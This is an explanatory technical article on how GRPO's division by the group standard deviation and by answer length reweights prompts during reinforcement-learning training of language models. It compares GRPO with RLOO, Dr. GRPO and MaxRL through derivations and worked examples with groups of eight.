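# Advantage normalization biases in group-relative policy optimization (GRPO)

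## How GRPO turns a group of answers into a training update

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training large language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a checking program or a second model scores each one, and GRPO makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and it spread widely after the company used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Much of the work since then uses verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The checker compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests.

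GRPO's formula divides by the spread of the scores within the group and by the length of each answer. The textbook theory of reinforcement learning uses neither division. Since 2025, many papers have argued that these divisions change what the model learns rather than just rescaling the update, and they usually call the effects "biases". Following the argument takes a few lines of calculus and some arithmetic on groups of eight.

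### The policy gradient and the baseline

A language model with parameters θ assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. Training aims to raise the mean reward, which is the sum over all possible answers of probability times reward. To improve that sum, a trainer must know how it changes with θ, and nobody can list every possible answer. Calculus offers a way round: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. With that substitution the sum becomes an average over answers that the model itself writes, and a trainer can estimate it by sampling:

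$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. Here J is the mean reward, R(x, y) is the reward of one answer, and the gradient of log π is the direction in parameter space that makes that answer more likely. The trainer moves the parameters along that direction in proportion to the reward. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, does this, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the later methods back to the same formula. Because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), every token in the answer gets the same multiplier, whether it belonged to a good step or a bad one.

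Gradient estimates from raw rewards are noisy, so trainers usually subtract a baseline b from the reward R to reduce the noise. The difference, R − b, is the advantage, a signed number that multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability, log π. Subtracting b does not change the expected update. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1 for any θ, so their gradients add up to 0. That sum equals the average gradient of log π over the model's own answers, so the baseline term, which is b times this average, is also 0. This holds only if b does not depend on the particular answer being scored.

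A toy model shows how subtracting a baseline can reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. A single parameter controls the success rate p through the logistic function, so the gradient of log π is 1 − p for a correct answer and −p for a wrong one. At p = 0.5, without a baseline, a correct answer gives an estimate of 0.5 and a wrong one gives 0, for an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, both give exactly 0.25, which removes the variance without changing the average. A baseline often reduces variance, but not always. At p = 0.9, a baseline of 0.9 raises the variance in this model from about 0.001 to 0.058, because the rare wrong answers have large gradients that raw 0/1 rewards would multiply by zero.

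### The group mean in place of a value model

The natural baseline is the model's expected reward on the prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for language models before GRPO, estimates it with a value model, a second neural network that learns to predict future reward from a partly written answer. *DeepSeekMath* drops this network for two reasons. It is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train to be accurate at every token, because the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

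GRPO samples G answers to the prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. With 0/1 rewards and k correct answers, that mean is k/G, an estimate of the success rate p. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses how using this estimate instead of the true expected reward affects the gradient, in a version of the algorithm without the two divisions. For a given prompt, the main part of the gradient's squared error is the same with either baseline and shrinks in proportion to 1/G. The extra error from estimating the baseline shrinks faster, as 1/G². DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers per question, enough to make the extra error small. After GRPO training, their 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

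The full objective in *DeepSeekMath*, with slightly simplified notation, averages a term Lᵢ over the answers in a group, and each Lᵢ is itself an average over the tokens t of answer i:

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\right]$$

$$L_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}$$

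$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\sigma}$$

In these formulas, |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρ is the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer. Clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once ρ is more than ε away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. The KL term, weighted by β, penalises drift from a reference model. Many later recipes for reasoning models omit this term, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

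The two disputed divisions are the σ under the advantage and the 1/|yᵢ| in front of the sum over tokens. They are easiest to see when the trainer takes a single step on each fresh batch, as DeepSeek's researchers did. Every ratio ρ then equals 1 and the clipping is idle. Apart from the KL term, the update for one prompt is the average over the group of

$$\frac{1}{|y_i|}\cdot\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sigma}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

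Next to the plain policy gradient, this expression has a subtraction and two divisions. The subtraction turns out to be innocent.

### Why centring changes only the step size

The group mean includes the reward of the answer being evaluated, so it seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on that answer. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead uses the mean reward of the other G − 1 answers as the baseline for each answer. This mean is independent of the answer, so the gradient estimate stays exactly unbiased. *Back to Basics* (2024) brought this estimator to language-model training and credits it to a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues.

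The two baselines differ by less than they seem to. Write bᵢ for the RLOO baseline. The group's total reward is Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so the group mean is that total divided by G, and subtracting it from Rᵢ gives

$$R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

The mean-centred advantage is thus the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G. This factor is 7/8 for a group of eight answers and about 0.98 for a group of 64. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the group-mean version biased for this reason, which is statistically correct. But if all groups are the same size, the factor is the same for every answer and prompt, so it shortens the update without changing its direction, and a slightly larger learning rate compensates. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) therefore treats RLOO as practically equivalent to Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), the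 variant that keeps the centring and drops both divisions.

Their paper also notes that the equivalence fails when the answers come from a slightly different model than the one in training and the trainer clips the token ratios to keep them in bounds. The weighted gradients of log π then no longer average to zero, so subtracting a constant from all rewards changes the expected update, and the group mean generally introduces a bias of its own. This bias comes from the clipping and is separate from any effect of the two divisions.

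Zhou and colleagues show what "group relative" means by rewriting the leave-one-out update as an average over all pairs of answers in the group. Each pair contributes half the difference of the two rewards times the difference of the two gradients, so a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. A group of eight has 28 pairs. If four answers are correct, 16 of the pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. If only one is correct, seven pairs do, and if none is correct, no pairs do and the update is zero.

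### Groups of eight, worked through

For 0/1 rewards, if k of the G answers in a group are correct, the group standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick (2026) centre their analysis on this formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The standard deviation is largest when the group splits evenly between correct and wrong answers, and zero when all answers receive the same reward. With four of eight correct, the mean and σ are both 0.5, so a correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets −1. With one of eight correct, the mean is 0.125 and σ is about 0.331, so the correct answer gets 0.875/0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets about −0.38.

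| Correct answers (k of 8) | σ | RLOO advantage, right / wrong | Mean-centred advantage, right / wrong | GRPO advantage, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +1.00 / −0.14 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.57 / −0.57 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.14 / −1.00 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 / none | 0 / none | 0 / none |

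In every row the mean-centred figures are 7/8 of the RLOO figures, but their ratio to the GRPO figures varies. Dividing by σ doubles the advantages in the evenly split group and roughly triples them in the groups with one or seven correct, which changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. It does not change the balance between right and wrong answers within a group. The length division acts on single answers, so two wrong answers with the same advantage of −0.38 get different pushes per token if their lengths differ.

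When all eight answers are wrong, or all are right, the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations commonly add a small constant to σ, which makes the advantages zero, so the group gives no reward gradient. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) analyses a version with this constant. Ties are routine with a checker that returns only 0 or 1. They mattered less in the original setting, because DeepSeek's researchers scored answers with a learned reward model, whose finely graded scores seldom tie exactly.

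### Three meanings of "bias"

Papers on GRPO use "bias" to mean at least three different things, and some of their disagreements disappear once those meanings are distinguished.

An update has objective bias if, on average, it follows the gradient of some quantity other than mean reward. Sampling more answers does not remove this bias. Davis and Recht show that with 0/1 rewards, the choice of advantage determines what training maximizes. Plain REINFORCE maximizes the success rate p, averaged over prompts. For large groups, and ignoring answer length, GRPO's division by σ changes the quantity being maximized from p to approximately 2·arcsin(√p), which rises fastest near p = 0 and p = 1. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the same function but limits the claim to training on fresh samples rather than repeated updates on an old batch. Liu, Chen and colleagues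 (2025) also mean objective bias when they call both of GRPO's divisions biased and their own variant unbiased in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which proposed Dr. GRPO. An objective bias need not be a mistake, since someone might want to maximize the other quantity.

An estimate is biased if it is wrong on average, and some estimates are biased only under a certain condition. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias that appears when only mixed groups are counted, meaning those with at least one right and one wrong answer. The estimate k/G equals p on average over all groups, but not over mixed groups alone. For a prompt with p = 0.1 and groups of eight, about 43% of groups contain no correct answer. In the rest, the mean reward averages 0.176, so the estimated advantages are too low by 0.076 on average. The paper's title is stronger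 than its theorem, and the text acknowledges that the estimate is unbiased over all groups. Part of the effect is also not new. A correct answer to this prompt should have an advantage of 0.9 but gets 0.7875 on average in a mixed group. That is 7/8 of 0.9, so practically the whole shortfall for correct answers comes from the harmless factor (G − 1)/G. The restriction to mixed groups mainly affects wrong answers, which get about −0.17 on average instead of the true value of −0.1.

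Behavioural bias, finally, is a tendency in what the trained model does, such as writing long wrong answers. It is the easiest kind of bias to observe but the hardest to attribute to a cause. Liu and colleagues found that wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning on worked examples, averaged about 8,200 characters, against 5,000 for correct ones. This gap alone doesn't show that GRPO's length division is the cause, because the base model's wrong answers were already longer before any reinforcement learning, at about 1,040 characters against 620. Liu and colleagues guess that hard questions lead to both longer answers and more errors. Attributing the tendency to a term in the formula requires training with and without that term and comparing the results.

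## What dividing by the group's standard deviation does to easy and hard prompts

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues described a "question-level difficulty bias" in GRPO. When nearly all responses in a group get the same reward, σ is small, so dividing by it gives more weight in the update to questions that are very easy or very hard for the current model. Liu and colleagues note that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning. But trainers usually compute the standard deviation over a whole batch, so all questions share one divisor and keep their relative weights. GRPO computes a separate divisor for each question, and Dr. GRPO removes that divisor.

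This description omits what the weights are being compared with. We can work that out from the algebra of a single group, which also explains why other papers describe the bias in the opposite way.

### The update from one group

Suppose k of the G answers to a prompt are correct, with at least one correct and one wrong. For each answer, let s be the gradient of its log-probability, and let s̄₊ and s̄₋ be the averages of s over the correct and wrong answers, respectively. The analysis below omits the length division, the clipping and the KL term.

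A correct answer has the advantage (1 − k/G)/σ, which equals (G − k)/(Gσ). A wrong answer has −k/(Gσ). The update averages advantage times s over the group. The correct answers' gradients sum to k·s̄₊ and the wrong answers' gradients to (G − k)·s̄₋, so

$$g=\frac{1}{G}\left[\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,k\,\bar s_+-\frac{k}{G\sigma}\,(G-k)\,\bar s_-\right]=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\,\sigma}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

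For 0/1 rewards, k(G − k)/G² is σ². With the division, one σ cancels. Without it, σ² remains:

$$g_{\text{GRPO}}=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\sigma^2\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Bay and Yearick call the GRPO half of this result the group-standard-deviation identity. It is exact for any group size and any number of model parameters. Before Bay and Yearick named it, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng had presented both factors together in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, crediting the GRPO factor to earlier work by Deng and colleagues.

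For any one group, then, the two methods push the model in exactly the same direction, towards the correct answers and away from the wrong ones. Only the multiplier differs. In groups of eight it takes these values:

| Correct answers (k of 8) | With the division (σ) | Without it (σ²) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3.02 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 2.31 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 2.07 |
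| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

Dividing by σ at least doubles every update. A uniform doubling would be the same as a higher learning rate, so only the variation in the last column matters. The division scales up the update for a group with one correct answer by a factor about 1.5 times as large as for an evenly split group. This reduces the even group's multiplier from 2.3 times that of the one-correct group to 1.5 times.

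### Evenly split groups still have the largest multiplier

The table shows that the multiplier is largest for an even split and falls towards zero as a group approaches unanimity. The phrase "difficulty bias" can wrongly suggest that GRPO learns most from nearly unanimous groups. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also contradicts the table, writing that the formula "shouts loudest about the prompts that are almost decided" and puts little emphasis on contested ones.

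The misreading comes from looking at single answers instead of whole groups. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for groups of 16. A lone correct answer gets an advantage of √15, about 3.87, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1. But the first group has only one correct answer, and its fifteen wrong answers get about −0.26 each. Averaged over the whole group, correct answers contribute 3.87/16, or 0.24, in the first group and 8/16, or 0.5, in the even group. Verma also states that nearly unanimous groups get systematically larger advantages, but this is true only of the answers in the minority. The average absolute advantage in a group is 2σ, which in groups of eight is 0.66 with one correct answer and 1 with four.

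Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the weights of single answers in closed form. If the success rate is p and the group is large, GRPO weights each correct answer by √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one by √(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.1 these are 3 and 1/3, so the update strongly reinforces each rare success and only mildly penalizes each failure. At p = 0.9 the weights swap, and the rare failures bear the heavy penalty. Correct answers make up a fraction p of the sample, so their combined weight is

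$$p\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The wrong answers' combined weight is the same. The high weight on a rare answer therefore only partly makes up for its rarity.

The size of the update equals σ only if the contrast s̄₊ − s̄₋ has length 1, as it always does in a toy model with a single parameter. Bay and Yearick nevertheless describe σ as exactly the size of the update, and *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) likewise gives √(p(1 − p)) as the exact size of the gradient at each step. In a language model, the length of the contrast varies from prompt to prompt and also depends on k. When only one answer is correct, s̄₊ is that answer's own gradient, so no averaging cancels the variation specific to that answer, and the contrast tends to be longer. If the gradients of different answers are all equally long and at right angles to one another, the longer contrast exactly offsets the smaller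 σ, and every mixed group produces an update of the same length. Much of that length would be noise, which averages out over many groups. The claim that evenly split groups get the largest updates therefore holds for the multiplier σ, but not necessarily for the gradient lengths that a trainer would log.

### From the multiplier to the objective

Whether the extremes get too much weight depends on how the contrast relates to the success rate. The gradient ∇p is the sum, over all correct answers, of each answer's probability times its s. Dividing by p turns that sum into an average over correct answers, so s̄₊ is ∇p/p on average. Over all answers, right and wrong, s averages to zero, which forces s̄₋ to average −∇p/(1 − p). Subtracting gives

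$$\mathbb{E}[\bar s_+-\bar s_-]=\frac{\nabla p}{p}+\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

In a large group σ² approaches p(1 − p). Dr. GRPO's multiplier then cancels the denominator exactly and leaves ∇p, the gradient of the mean reward. GRPO's multiplier, √(p(1 − p)), cancels only part of it:

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big[\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big]$$

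This is the arcsine objective that *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* and Davis and Recht both published in October 2025. Its slope is the difficulty weight

$$w(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which says how much the objective gains from a small rise in the success rate of a prompt. The weight is 2 at p = 0.5, about 3.3 at 0.1 and 0.9, and about 4.6 at 0.05 and 0.95. For Dr. GRPO it is 1 everywhere.

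The two descriptions of GRPO therefore agree, even though its multiplier on the contrast is highest at an even split and its weight on the success rate is lowest there. In the one-parameter model, a small increase in the parameter raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the success rate barely moves near 0 and 1. This makes the mean-reward gradient small at the extremes. GRPO increases the gradient there, but it remains no larger than the gradient in the middle.

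Raising one prompt's success rate from 50% to 55% adds 0.10 to GRPO's objective. Raising another's from 5% to 10% adds 0.19, and so does raising a third's from 90% to 95%. Each change raises the prompt's mean reward by the same 0.05. So the division gives the same extra weight to hard prompts and to prompts the model has almost mastered.

Both objectives reach their maximum when the model always answers every prompt correctly. Davis and Recht note that if the training set had only one prompt, maximizing p would be equivalent to maximizing any increasing function of p. The weight matters when many prompts share the same parameters and an update that helps one prompt helps another less, or harms it. It then determines how much progress on one prompt counts relative to progress on another.

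Statisticians have long used the arcsine function as a variance-stabilizing transform. The observed fraction k/G has variance p(1 − p)/G, which depends on p, while the variance of 2·arcsin(√(k/G)) is approximately 1/G for any p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* leaves open whether this property also makes training more stable.

Mroueh's analysis derives the same weight in a different way. It idealizes training as a series of rounds, each of which finds the best possible policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β. Rewards in each round are standardized with the success rate from the round before, and w is the weight at that success rate. If ε, the constant that implementations add to the denominator, is zero, each round sets the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), to the reference model's log-odds plus w/β. Repeating the calculation without the division gives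 a shift of 1/β for every prompt. For example, suppose training starts from the reference model with β = 1, which is much larger than practical values but simplifies the arithmetic. In the first round, a prompt with a 5% success rate rises to 84% with the division and 13% without it. A prompt with a 50% success rate rises to 88% with the division and 73% without it.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* uses a similar idealized setting to measure the KL divergence between the initial model and the best model under the penalty. When β is large, this divergence is approximately p(1 − p)/(2β²) with raw 0/1 rewards, so the best model for a very easy or very hard question is close to the initial model. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the divergence approximately 1/(2β²) for every question, even though the multiplier on each update still depends on difficulty.

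### Why some papers report the opposite bias

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, also find a difficulty bias in GRPO, but in their account it gives very easy and very hard questions too little weight. They start from the contrast between correct and wrong answers and treat an equal multiplier on every question as neutral. By that standard, GRPO's multiplier of √(p(1 − p)) is too small when p is near 0 or 1. At p = 0.1, it is 60% of its maximum. Li and colleagues argue that when one answer in ten is correct, training should take the opportunity to learn from it.

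Their algebra agrees with the derivation above, but they use a different reference point. GRPO overweights very easy and very hard prompts relative to the gradient of the mean reward, and underweights them relative to an equal multiplier on every contrast. Their conclusion that Dr. GRPO's multiplier, p(1 − p), reduces the imbalance does not follow. At p = 0.1, that multiplier is only 36% of its maximum, compared with 60% for GRPO's, so Dr. GRPO is less balanced than GRPO by their own standard. An equal multiplier would require dividing by σ² instead of σ, which moves further from the gradient of the mean reward than GRPO does.

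These effects don't establish whether the reweighting is a fault. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), for example, defends using a separate divisor for each prompt, based on the local curvature of the objective.

### How group size and ε soften the effect

In the large-group formula, w(p) grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. In actual groups it cannot. Davis and Recht derived the exact objective for any group size and any value of ε. With ε set to zero, their formula gives these weights:

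| Success rate p | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, large-group limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

With very large groups, a prompt with a 5% success rate has 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate, but with groups of eight it has only 1.33 times the weight. For groups of size G, the weight never exceeds √(G − 1), however hard the prompt is. This limit is 2.65 for groups of eight and 7.9 for groups of 64. Dr. GRPO gives prompts a weight of (G − 1)/G at every success rate, which is the same harmless factor by which it differs from RLOO.

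The cap exists because the trainer divides by the standard deviation it observes in the group, and the true standard deviation can be much smaller. At p = 0.05 the true value is 0.22. About two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer and contribute nothing to the update. Each remaining group has at least one correct answer in eight, so the trainer divides by 0.33 or more. The large-group formula uses a divisor of 0.22, so it overestimates the size of the updates.

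Bay and Yearick turn this shortfall into a rule for choosing the group size. A group of G answers produces, on average, a fraction of the large-group gradient that is roughly

$$1-\frac{1}{8\,G\,p(1-p)}$$

The approximation works best for large groups and moderate success rates. At p = 0.05 with eight answers, it gives 0.67, while the exact fraction is 0.54. By exact calculation, a prompt with a 50% success rate requires 11 answers to reach 95% of the large-group gradient, and one with a 5% success rate requires 69. Bay and Yearick call the fraction "fidelity", which assumes that the arcsine objective is the target. If the goal is to maximize the mean reward, part of the shortfall is desirable because it brings the weights closer to equal.

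The constant ε can soften the effect too, but only if it is fairly large. Davis and Recht show that raising it moves the objective towards plain p. When ε is much larger than σ, every group has nearly the same divisor, so the division amounts to a change of learning rate. The tiny constants that prevent division by zero have almost no effect. The smallest nonzero σ in a group of eight is 0.331, and adding 0.0001 to it changes the advantages by about 0.03%. With an ε of 0.5, the divisor would be 0.83 for a group with one correct answer and 1 for an evenly split group, so the division would favour the one-correct group by a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.5.

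Mroueh adds ε to the variance, inside the square root. This keeps the weight finite at p = 0 and p = 1, where it becomes 1/√ε, and makes each round's success rate a continuous function of the previous round's. The proof that training has a fixed point relies on this continuity. In groups of ordinary size, sampling limits the weight to a value far below 1/√ε when ε is small.

### The effect on a large problem set

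How much the reweighting matters in practice depends on how many prompts lie near the extremes. Bay and Yearick estimated this with Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. Each problem comes with a success rate, measured by having the language model Llama-3.1-8B attempt it 64 times. They gave each problem a gradient share proportional to √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO and to p(1 − p) for Dr. GRPO, and added up the shares by difficulty:

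| Problems by success rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, large-group limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| From 0.4 to 0.6 | 22.8% | 17.5% |

In the limit of large groups, the division raises the share of the extreme problems by a factor of about 1.8. Most of this increase disappears in groups of eight, for which Bay and Yearick measured shares of 14.3% with Dr. GRPO and 17.0% with GRPO in a simulation. That is a rise of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 10.8 in the limit. The simulated figure is the better guide for trainers who use small groups.

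Both comparisons assume that the contrast between right and wrong answers is equally long for every problem, which is unlikely to hold for a language model. The Big-Math table also describes one model at one moment, and success rates shift during training. However, Big-Math is not alone in having many prompts near the extremes. Li and colleagues tracked success rates while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and found them widely spread, with many near 0 or 1.

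The simulation has 6,000 "prompts", each with its own copy of the one-parameter logistic model in place of a language model. Bay and Yearick drew the initial success rates from Big-Math. At each of 150 steps, the simulation drew a group of eight random right-or-wrong outcomes for every prompt and updated that prompt's parameter by the resulting gradient. The prompts that started in the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO.

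That gap has two possible causes, the weighting and the step size. The division at least doubles every update, and the paper's description of the run gives no learning rates. If both methods used the same one, GRPO took larger steps on every prompt, including those at 50%. In this toy model, with large groups and equal learning rates, a prompt climbs from 5% to 50% three times as fast with the division as without it. Doubling Dr. GRPO's learning rate, which makes the two methods equally fast at p = 0.5, reduces the ratio to 1.5. With groups of eight and the same kind of matching, the ratio is below 1.33. The reweighting does speed up hard prompts, but a difference in step size could account for much of the gap between 0.99 and 0.88.

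The toy model also leaves out competition between prompts. Each prompt has its own parameter, so progress on a hard prompt never hurts performance on an easier one, and with enough steps either method would bring nearly all success rates close to 1. In a language model, prompts share parameters, so the difficulty weights can affect which problems the model learns to solve as well as how quickly it learns them. Bay and Yearick say the natural next test is a full language-model run that logs gradient shares by difficulty.

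## Other divisors, and whether the reweighting is a fault

A trainer can divide by something other than the group standard deviation, and each choice weights the prompts differently. If the trainer subtracts the mean reward and divides by a function D of the success rate p, then for large groups the average update for a prompt is ∇p/D(p), so the prompt's difficulty weight is w(p) = 1/D(p). The objective is the function of p whose derivative is w(p).

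| Divisor | Objective | w(p) | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dr. GRPO) | p | 1 | 1 (0.88) | 1 (0.88) | 1 (0.88) |
| Group standard deviation (GRPO) | 2·arcsin(√p) | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 4.59 (2.47) | 2 (1.86) | 4.59 (2.47) |
| Group mean reward (MaxRL) | log p | 1/p | 20 (6.03) | 2 (1.98) | 1.05 (1.05) |
| Group variance | log(p/(1−p)) | 1/(p(1−p)) | 21.05 (7.09) | 4 (3.97) | 21.05 (7.09) |
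| Standard deviation of the whole batch, σ_B | p/σ_B | 1/σ_B | 1/σ_B | 1/σ_B | 1/σ_B |

The figures in brackets are the exact weights for groups of eight. A higher learning rate multiplies a whole row by a constant, so only the ratios within a row matter. In the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation gives a prompt with a 5% success rate 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. The ratio is 5.3 when dividing by the variance and 10 when dividing by the mean. With groups of eight, these three ratios fall to 1.3, 1.8 and 3.0.

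Only the group mean treats easy and hard prompts differently. It gives a 95% prompt about half the weight of an evenly split one.

Within a single group, dividing by the variance gives every contrast the same multiplier, which Li and colleagues took as neutral. Dividing by the mean gives a multiplier of 1 − k/G, which is 0.875 when one of eight answers is correct and 0.125 when seven are.

Davis and Recht also mention BNPO (beta normalization policy optimization), a 2025 method that divides by the density of a beta distribution. Up to a constant, that density is p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1). Setting a = b = 1 gives no division, a = b = 1.5 gives division by the standard deviation, a = b = 2 by the variance, and a = 2 with b = 1 by the mean. Beta densities therefore cover every difficulty weight in the table.

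Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch preserves the prompts' relative weights, but it works like a learning-rate schedule because the divisor changes from step to step. With 0/1 rewards, the divisor depends only on the overall share of correct answers in the batch. If that share rises from 50% to 95% during training, the divisor falls from 0.5 to 0.22, and the updates become 2.3 times as large as they would otherwise be.

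### MaxRL: dividing by the group mean

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere proposed dividing by the group mean. Their method, MaxRL, aims to maximize log p, where p is the language model's probability of answering correctly. They start from supervised learning, where classifiers are usually trained to maximize the logarithm of the probability they give to the right label. In their view, trainers maximize p instead of log p for language models only because they cannot differentiate through the sampling and checking of answers.

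The link between the two objectives runs through pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct. All k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The logarithm has a series in these failure probabilities:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Differentiating it term by term gives

$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k=\big[1+(1-p)+(1-p)^2+\dots\big]\nabla p$$

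The leading term alone is ∇p, so ordinary reinforcement learning keeps one term of the series and drops the rest. All the terms together add up to a weight of 1/p. Stopping after T terms gives

$$w_T(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}$$

At p = 0.05, this weight is 1 with one term, 6.7 with eight and 19.2 with 64, against a limit of 20. At p = 0.5, it already reaches 1.99 with eight terms, against a limit of 2, so the later terms matter only for hard prompts.

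The trainer can estimate the gradient of log p without estimating each pass@k gradient separately. This gradient is ∇p/p, which equals the average of s over correct answers, where s is the gradient of an answer's log-probability. The trainer can therefore sample N answers and average s over the K correct ones, making no update if K is zero. REINFORCE sums the same K gradients but divides by N instead of K.

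This small change makes the objective depend on the number of samples, N. When a group contains a success, its correct answers are random samples of the model's correct answers, so the estimate averages exactly ∇p/p. A group without a success contributes zero. The overall average is therefore ∇p/p times the probability of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and that product is the series cut off after N terms. More samples reduce noise in both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but in MaxRL they also move the objective towards log p. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, going from eight to 64 samples raises the share of groups that contribute from 34% to 96%, and the prompt's weight rises in proportion.

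To reduce noise, MaxRL also subtracts the average of s over all N answers, which is zero in expectation. Up to a constant factor, each answer's multiplier then becomes the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{mean}(R)}$$

In a group of eight with one correct answer, that answer gets +7 and each wrong answer gets −1. With four correct, the advantages are +1 and −1, and with seven correct, they are +0.14 and −1. The trainer skips groups with no correct answer, so it doesn't apply the subtraction to them either, which leaves the series one term shorter. The bracketed figures in the table therefore use seven terms for groups of eight.

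Davis and Recht had already published part of this theory in October 2025. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes their results as asymptotic, but they gave the objective of the successes-only average for any number of samples, and it equals the truncated series up to a constant. They also described how to target log p exactly by sampling until a fixed number of correct answers arrives. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, that takes 20 attempts per correct answer on average.

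Davis and Recht doubt that maximizing log p counts as maximum likelihood. They argue that log p is a true likelihood only if each prompt has a single correct answer. MaxRL avoids this requirement by treating "the answer was correct" as the observed event. But maximum likelihood owes much of its theoretical appeal to recovering an unknown distribution from noisy data, and here there is none to recover, because a correct answer is the target for every prompt. The case for log p rests mainly on how it weights prompts and on the experiments.

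### What the MaxRL experiments measured

One experiment used image classification, where ordinary cross-entropy training optimizes log p exactly. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 network from random weights on ImageNet, sampling class labels and rewarding the right one. The initial success rate was about 0.1%. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL came close to cross-entropy training. GRPO improved but stayed behind, and REINFORCE was still below 0.3% after 1,500 steps. The researchers caution that REINFORCE may have failed because the network started from random weights.

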